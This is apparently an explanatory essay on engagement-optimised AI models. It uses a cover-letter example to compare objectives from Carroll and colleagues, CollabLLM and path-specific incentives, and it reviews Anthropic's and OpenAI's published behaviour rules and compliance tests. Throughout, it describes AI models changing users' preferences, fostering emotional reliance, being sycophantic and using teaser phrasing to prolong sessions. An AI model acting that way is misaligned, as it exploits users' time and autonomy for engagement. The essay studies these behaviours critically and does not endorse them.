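| The applicant's at each moment | 30 | 92 |
| The applicant's at the end | 30 | 100 |

### The start, the end or somewhere in between

Judging by the applicant's initial preferences stops a company from changing the applicant's taste and then counting the result as a success, but it also ignores everything the applicant learns. Carroll and colleagues call this problem lock-in. In one of their examples, a developer trains a therapy chatbot on the current preferences of Charlie, who endorses some unhealthy patterns of thought. The chatbot will encourage those patterns, even if Charlie would otherwise have come to question them.

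How well initial preferences work as a target also depends on when the company records them. If it first measured the applicant's preferences after a month of friendly sessions, the objective would favour more of those sessions, by 100 points to 30. If the applicant then lost interest in chatting, the objective would favour renewing that interest. Repeating the measurement may not help, because an applicant kept in the same state by the system will express the same preference again.

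Even an assistant that serves people's initial preferences can change those preferences. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man wants above all to be a poet, even if it makes him unhappy. An assistant that serves this ambition will encourage him to write. Once he lives as a poet he hates it, but the assistant keeps encouraging him because it still scores well by his original ambition.

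Judging by what the applicant wants at the end has the advantage of hindsight, since they may know by then whether the letter led to an interview. However, it gives the system the most freedom to influence people, because the original applicant's objections no longer count. As with Bob and the conspiracy theories, the system can then score higher by changing the user within a single session, and the friendly assistant wins by 10 points to 3.

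A compromise is to judge each session by the standard the applicant would have had by then without the assistant. This allows for changes the assistant didn't cause, such as the wish for company that anyone might feel after weeks of rejections. But the assistant gets no credit for helping someone develop better standards than they would have reached alone. Carroll and colleagues also consider a stricter objective, under which the system must not change how the person's preferences develop at all. In most of their examples, the system can meet this objective only by doing nothing.

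The company could instead treat one standard as the right one, such as the standard the applicant holds when rested and well informed. This works if the standard is well chosen, but somebody has to choose it, and the case of the poet shows that pursuing one standard can lead a person away from that standard.

### Requiring every version of the user to agree

Carroll and colleagues' own proposal is to require that every standard the person might come to hold rates the system at least as highly as doing nothing. If *EU*(θ, π) is the expected total score of strategy π by standard θ, the requirement is

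*EU*(θ, π) ≥ *EU*(θ, do nothing) for every reachable θ.

Among the strategies that pass, the system should choose one that no other beats on one standard without doing worse on another.

For the applicant, the answer depends on what "do nothing" means. Carroll and colleagues take it to mean a world without the system. If that world scores 0 by both the original standard and the new one, ten friendly sessions pass with scores of 20 and 100, and ten brief ones pass with 30 and 30. Every mixture of the two also passes. Replacing a brief session with a friendly one loses 1 point by the original standard and gains 7 by the new one, so no mixture beats another by both standards. The requirement therefore doesn't determine which mixture to choose.

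A company could make the requirement stricter by comparing the friendly assistant with an ordinary brief one. Any friendly session would then fail, because the applicant would originally have preferred a brief one. But some useful help would fail the same test. Instead of chatting, the assistant might check the letter against the job advertisement. The applicant finds this fussy at first and gives it 2 points, but values it at 10 after seeing what the check catches. These scores are the same as for the friendly sessions, so the check fails too.

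Carroll and colleagues suspect there is no definitive answer. They are still cautiously optimistic, because people can help friends whose wishes change, in ways both find acceptable, without a theory of how to do it.

### Whether the new taste should count

There is a good case for respecting the applicant's enjoyment of longer talks. They have now tried both kinds of session, but had tried only one at the start. People acquire a taste for exercise or difficult music in the same way, and we don't usually hold them to their first impressions. Looking for work can be lonely, so the talks may do the applicant good. An assistant that refused to chat because its user had once asked only for a shorter letter would be condescending and unhelpful.

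If a company tried many versions of an assistant and kept the one whose users stayed longest, those users would probably enjoy staying whether or not the conversations were good for them. Their enjoyment would therefore be weak evidence of benefit. Enjoyment may not be what keeps them there, either. In the month-long trial by Kirk and colleagues, people grew sadder about parting from a warm assistant while finding it less engaging than they had at first.

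There would be less doubt if the applicant still wanted the talks after two weeks away, or after learning that the company had trained the assistant to prolong them, or if they were sending as many applications as before. None of this would be conclusive, because people can be glad to have a preference that someone else gave them for profit.

A company can let its assistant satisfy a user's taste without rewarding the assistant for doing so. If an applicant asks to chat, the assistant can chat with them, and the company can decline to count the extra minutes, or the approval that comes with them, as evidence that this version is better. That respects the applicant's wishes without favouring future versions that make more people want to chat.

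### Rewarding the finished task

The most direct alternative to optimising for engagement is to reward the assistant for doing what the user asked and penalise it for taking up the user's time. This is hard if training scores one reply at a time, because a clarifying question completes none of the task and so scores worse than a hasty attempt, even when it would save time later.

*CollabLLM* (2025) proposes scoring a reply by where it leads. For each candidate reply, a simulation produces possible continuations of the conversation. A function *R*\*(*t* | *g*) scores a whole conversation *t* against the user's goal *g*, and the reply's reward is its expected score:

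reward for a reply = the average of *R*\*(*t* | *g*) over the simulated continuations.

Training then teaches the model to prefer replies that lead to better conversations. The method itself is neutral about what "better" means. If *R*\* counted messages, the same procedure would teach the assistant to keep people talking. To protect the user's time, a developer could use

*R*\* = value of the result − *c* × minutes of the user's attention,

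where *c* is the cost of a minute. For a hypothetical example, let a correct letter be worth 10 points and a minute cost half a point. Shortening the letter takes 3 minutes, but 40% of first attempts cut something important, and repairing the damage takes another 6 minutes. Asking which job the letter is for takes 1 minute and reduces the failure rate to 10%. Every approach produces a correct letter in the end.

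| What the assistant does | Expected minutes | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Shortens the letter at once | 5.4 | 7.3 |
| Asks about the job, then shortens the letter | 4.6 | 7.7 |
| Shortens the letter and draws the applicant into a chat | 15 | 2.5 |

The useful question wins and the chat loses badly. An engagement metric would rank the three in the opposite order.

The result depends on *c*, the penalty for each minute. If it is too low, it barely discourages padding, and if it is too high, the assistant will rush. Suppose a final check takes two minutes and raises the chance of a correct letter from 80% to 95%. The check adds 1.5 points and subtracts 2*c*, so it is worthwhile only if *c* is less than 0.75 points. The right penalty also varies between people. An applicant who wants to learn how to write such letters may be happy to spend an hour on one. Somebody who came to talk wants the conversation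 itself, and about a third of the new users in the Agnes experiment opened with a social message.

The developer also needs a reliable way to tell whether the assistant has finished the task. This is harder outside a simulation with a known goal, because real users leave much of what they want unsaid. They also sometimes accept a faulty answer without checking it, so their acceptance doesn't reliably show that the task is finished.

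If the judge uses only the opening message, the score has the same weakness as judging by the start. If an applicant realises halfway through that they need interview practice, the assistant would get no credit for providing it. The developer could add any goals that the user states later, but an assistant could then earn points by asking "Would you like to practise for the interview?" and getting a yes. Counting only the goals that users raise unprompted would prevent this, but the assistant would then get no credit for some offers that people welcome.

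### Waiting for a later verdict

A company could also base rewards on users' judgements collected some weeks after a session. These come too late to guide a fast training cycle, though, and changes in a user's taste can affect them. Such changes affect answers to factual questions, such as whether the applicant sent the letter, less than answers to questions about satisfaction.

The outcomes that matter most are also noisy, because whether an applicant gets an interview depends mainly on things other than the letter. If a better assistant raised the interview rate from 10% to 11%, an experiment would need nearly 15,000 applicants in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If only one person in twenty answered the survey, the company would have to send it to about 300,000 people in each group.

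Return visits are plentiful and can be measured without a survey. *Learning to Suggest Breaks* (2022), a paper on recommender systems, gives a mathematical reason to treat them as evidence of value. In its model, a user's rate of engagement rises if an item's value to the user, β, is greater than a natural rate of decay, α, and falls if β is smaller. A run of poor recommendations therefore drives the rate to zero, and the user leaves. A run of good ones would make the rate grow without limit, which is unrealistic, so the model adds a level of interest, between 0 and 1, that runs down during extended use. With this addition, a break can benefit the company as well as the user.

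*The Fault in Our Recommendations* (2024) reaches a similarly hopeful conclusion by a different method. In its theoretical model, optimising for engagement signals can greatly reduce the benefit to users. But a platform that gives enough weight to the future can get close to the best possible result for both engagement and users without ever measuring that benefit. It does this by showing popular items alongside risky ones that might prove very valuable. The popular items keep engagement up while the platform finds out which of the risky ones people value. An assistant that gives one reply at a time has less room to experiment this way.

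*System-2 Recommenders* (Agarwal, Usunier and colleagues, 2024) aims to separate utility from engagement with temporal point processes, which model when events happen. *Learning to Suggest Breaks* uses the same kind of mathematics. In psychology, "System 2" means slow, deliberate thinking, and "System 1" means fast, impulsive thinking. Timing might help to distinguish impulsive use from deliberate use because an impulse usually fades within hours, while a useful session gives someone a reason to come back weeks later.

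Lasting use is not reliable evidence that an assistant is useful, because habits last too. Two people might each open an assistant on four days a week, the first three times because it is useful and once out of habit, and the second once because it is useful and three times out of habit. Their visits would look identical in the log. If a two-week interruption halved the habitual visits and left the useful ones unchanged, the first person would come back 3.5 times a week and the second 2.5 times. An interruption can therefore distinguish usefulness from habit better than a long record of regular use can. But interrupting people at random takes away help that some of them need, and some may return out of attachment, which could be mistaken for usefulness.

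Judging an assistant by return visits can also penalise success. If a cover letter works, the applicant gets a job and stops asking about cover letters, which a model that treats falling use as a sign of low value would count as a failure. Return rates are more informative for recurring needs, such as questions about cooking or code, but a company would still want to know whether people came back with a new problem or with the same one unsolved.

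### Giving no credit for changing the user

Another approach keeps the measure of success but stops the assistant from profiting by changing people. It begins with a diagram of causes and effects. In the cover-letter case, an assistant's reply can affect the minutes it earns in two ways:

reply → minutes spent

reply → applicant's standard → minutes spent

The upper path is the applicant's response to the reply as they are now. The lower path runs through a change in the applicant.

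*The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) gives an intuitive test for whether a system has an incentive to control something. The test is whether the system's score would depend on its choice if it could choose its effect on that thing separately from all its other effects. For that to be so, the diagram must have a path from the system's decision to the thing and another from the thing to the score. The applicant's standard meets both conditions, so an assistant trained to maximise minutes of use over many sessions can have an incentive to change it.

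In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (2022), Farquhar, Carey and Everitt propose removing this incentive by giving the system credit only for effects that travel along permitted paths. They call the thing that the system should have no incentive to control the delicate state. For the applicant, the calculation might go like this:

1. Choose a baseline, such as the ordinary brief assistant.
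2. Predict how the applicant's standard would develop with that baseline.
3. Predict how long an applicant with that standard would spend with the friendly assistant.
4. Use that prediction as the friendly assistant's score.

If each point in the first table is a minute of use, ten friendly sessions earn 92 minutes by an ordinary count and ten brief ones earn 30. In the baseline, the applicant uses the brief assistant and never acquires a taste for talking, so the friendly assistant gets credit for only 20 minutes and loses. This method ignores the change in preferences, so the assistant gains nothing by causing or preventing it, whereas a penalty on preference shifts would subtract points for it.

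Like a short horizon, this method can remove the incentive to change what users want, but the change can still happen. It also doesn't fix a bad measure of success. For example, if more than one user in eight wanted company from the start, an assistant that was friendly to everyone would get more minutes of use than a brief one, even though most of its users would rather be finished.

The calculation is difficult in practice because it needs a good causal model of something nobody can observe directly. The developer has to predict how a person's standard would have developed and how that imaginary person would react. Omitting something from the diagram can also leave the incentive in place. If the developer marks the applicant's taste as delicate but forgets loneliness, an assistant could still gain by making people lonelier. Carroll and colleagues group this proposal with objectives that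 judge by the user's natural development, and it shares their weakness.

There is a strong argument for rewarding finished tasks wherever somebody other than the user can judge the result, since this is an easier way to get much of the benefit. If an independent check can establish whether the applicant's letter is shorter, accurate and complete, the applicant's taste doesn't affect the quality score, so the assistant can't raise that score by changing what the applicant likes. This helps little with emotional support or personal advice, where the worry about changed preferences is greatest.

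### Writing rules for behaviour

Companies can also write down how they want their assistants to behave, without having to measure anyone's preferences. Anthropic and OpenAI have both published such documents, which address engagement and reliance in different ways.

*Claude's Constitution* (Askell and Carlsmith), which Anthropic uses in training, relies mainly on the model's judgement. It instructs Claude not to foster excessive engagement or reliance on itself when this isn't in the person's genuine interest. Reliance is acceptable if the person "would endorse on reflection" relying on Claude in that way. For example, someone who asks for code may not want to learn to write it, but the situation is different if they have said they want to improve. If someone relies on Claude for emotional support, Claude may provide it while showing that it cares about the person having other sources of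 support. The document says Claude should be engaging only in the way that a trusted friend is, someone people return to because the friend adds something to their lives and not because they feel compelled.

This is close to choosing the reflective user's standard as the right one, and it raises the same question of who decides what that user would endorse. The constitution partly answers it by asking Claude to weigh several things, including the immediate request, the purpose behind it, the user's autonomy and their long-term well-being. In one example, similar to the cover-letter case, a person who asks for help with the flow of an essay probably doesn't want changes to its content. In another, Claude should point out other bugs it notices while fixing one, but not necessarily fix them. By that reasoning, Claude should shorten the letter, mention that it names the wrong company, and leave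 the rest to the applicant.

OpenAI relies more on ranked instructions. Its Model Spec (OpenAI, 2025) gives each instruction a level of authority. Users and developers can't override rules at the highest level, called root, while hints in the context can override guidelines at the lowest level. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026), the company added a section called "No other objectives" in September 2025 and one called "Respect real-world ties" the following month. The second section discourages language or behaviour that could contribute to isolation or emotional reliance on the assistant. It is at root level, so a developer who builds a companion app on OpenAI's models can't switch it off.

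OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes "No other objectives" as a commitment about the company's intentions, which are to optimise replies for user benefit and not for revenue or "non-beneficial time-on-site". The qualification is reasonable, since some long sessions are good for people, but the company still has to decide which of the applicant's fifteen minutes were beneficial. The applicant's answer may depend on whether the company asks before or after they come to like talking to the assistant.

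The levels of authority also partly settle whose judgement counts. Tone is a guideline, which a user's history can change without any request. Truthfulness and objectivity are firmer defaults that change only on explicit instruction because, as OpenAI puts it, they "shouldn't quietly drift based on vibes". An applicant who grew fond of chatting could therefore get a warmer assistant without asking for one, but not a less honest opinion of the letter. This protects the quality of the help but does less to prevent long sessions, because in the Agnes experiment, instructions that mainly changed the assistant's manner increased use.

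OpenAI has stricter arrangements for teenagers. It added principles for users under 18 in December 2025 and clarified those about relationships with the assistant in August 2026. The same month, OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) announced a version with features to promote healthy use and more controls for parents. ChatGPT automatically moves people to this version if they give an age between 13 and 17 or if its system estimates that they are under 18.

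### Whether models follow the rules

Training can override a written rule if it rewards the opposite behaviour. *SpecEval* (2025), a study of how well models follow their developers' behaviour specifications, cites the sycophantic April 2025 update to GPT-4o. OpenAI had trained that update partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, although its Model Spec already discouraged sycophancy. OpenAI acknowledges that training can teach behaviour that conflicts with the Model Spec, and says it treats such cases as serious bugs.

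OpenAI has since published a broad test of compliance with its Model Spec. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) describes 596 short conversations that cover 225 specific points in the Spec. A model replies to each conversation, and GPT-5 Thinking, another OpenAI model, grades the reply five times on a scale from 1 to 7. The reply counts as compliant if the median grade is 6 or 7.

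| Model | Compliant replies |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 72% |
| OpenAI o3 | 80% |
| GPT-5 Instant | 82% |
| GPT-5 Thinking | 89% |
| GPT-5.3 Instant | 84% |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 87% |

The newer models do better, probably in part because the Model Spec has changed since OpenAI trained the older ones. The model that did the grading got the highest score, and it may favour replies like its own. Guo and Wolfe advise against taking the absolute figures too seriously, because the test doesn't weight the points by importance or how often they come up.

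The test is of limited use for engagement and reliance. Guo and Wolfe give no separate result for either, and with fewer than three conversations per point on average, such a result would be very uncertain. The conversations are also short and mostly ordinary. Emotional reliance develops over weeks, and a model could pass every test of a single reply while gradually encouraging it.

In a post about protecting users' well-being, Anthropic reports evaluations of Claude's sycophancy and of how it handles conversations about suicide and self-harm. These behaviours are narrower than the problem Anthropic describes in a separate post on emotional uses of AI, where it says it wants to avoid AI systems exploiting people's emotions to increase engagement or revenue, whether because of their training or their makers' business incentives. A low rate of sycophancy is welcome, but an assistant can prolong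 a conversation without flattery, for instance by ending each reply with a hint that it has more to tell.

In March 2026, OpenAI updated GPT-5.3 Instant to reduce what it called teaser-style phrasing, including openings such as "You'll never believe…". This phrasing resembles the tactic that added the most messages in the farewell experiments by De Freitas and colleagues. The update shows that a company can identify and reduce a specific way of holding people's attention. OpenAI had added its "No other objectives" commitment six months earlier, but that was not enough to keep the teasers out. Training could have produced them by accident, so they don't prove that OpenAI broke the commitment.

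Rules against specific tactics work better as a supplement to a sound reward than as a substitute for one, because a reward that still favours long sessions will tend to encourage tactics the rules don't cover. If a developer penalises teasers but keeps releasing the version with the most return visits, it may end up with one that holds people by some other means.

Outsiders can talk to a model to test whether it uses teasers or tries to keep users from leaving, as *EUDAIMONIA* does for a wider set of behaviours, but they can't learn from its replies what the company rewarded in training or why it chose one version over another. Chan argues in *Transparency into Model Spec Adherence* that developers should describe how they make models follow their published specifications and report how far they succeed. To cover a promise about engagement, such a report would have to list the user signals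 that influenced training and the results that decided each release, including any time the company chose a version because more people came back to it.
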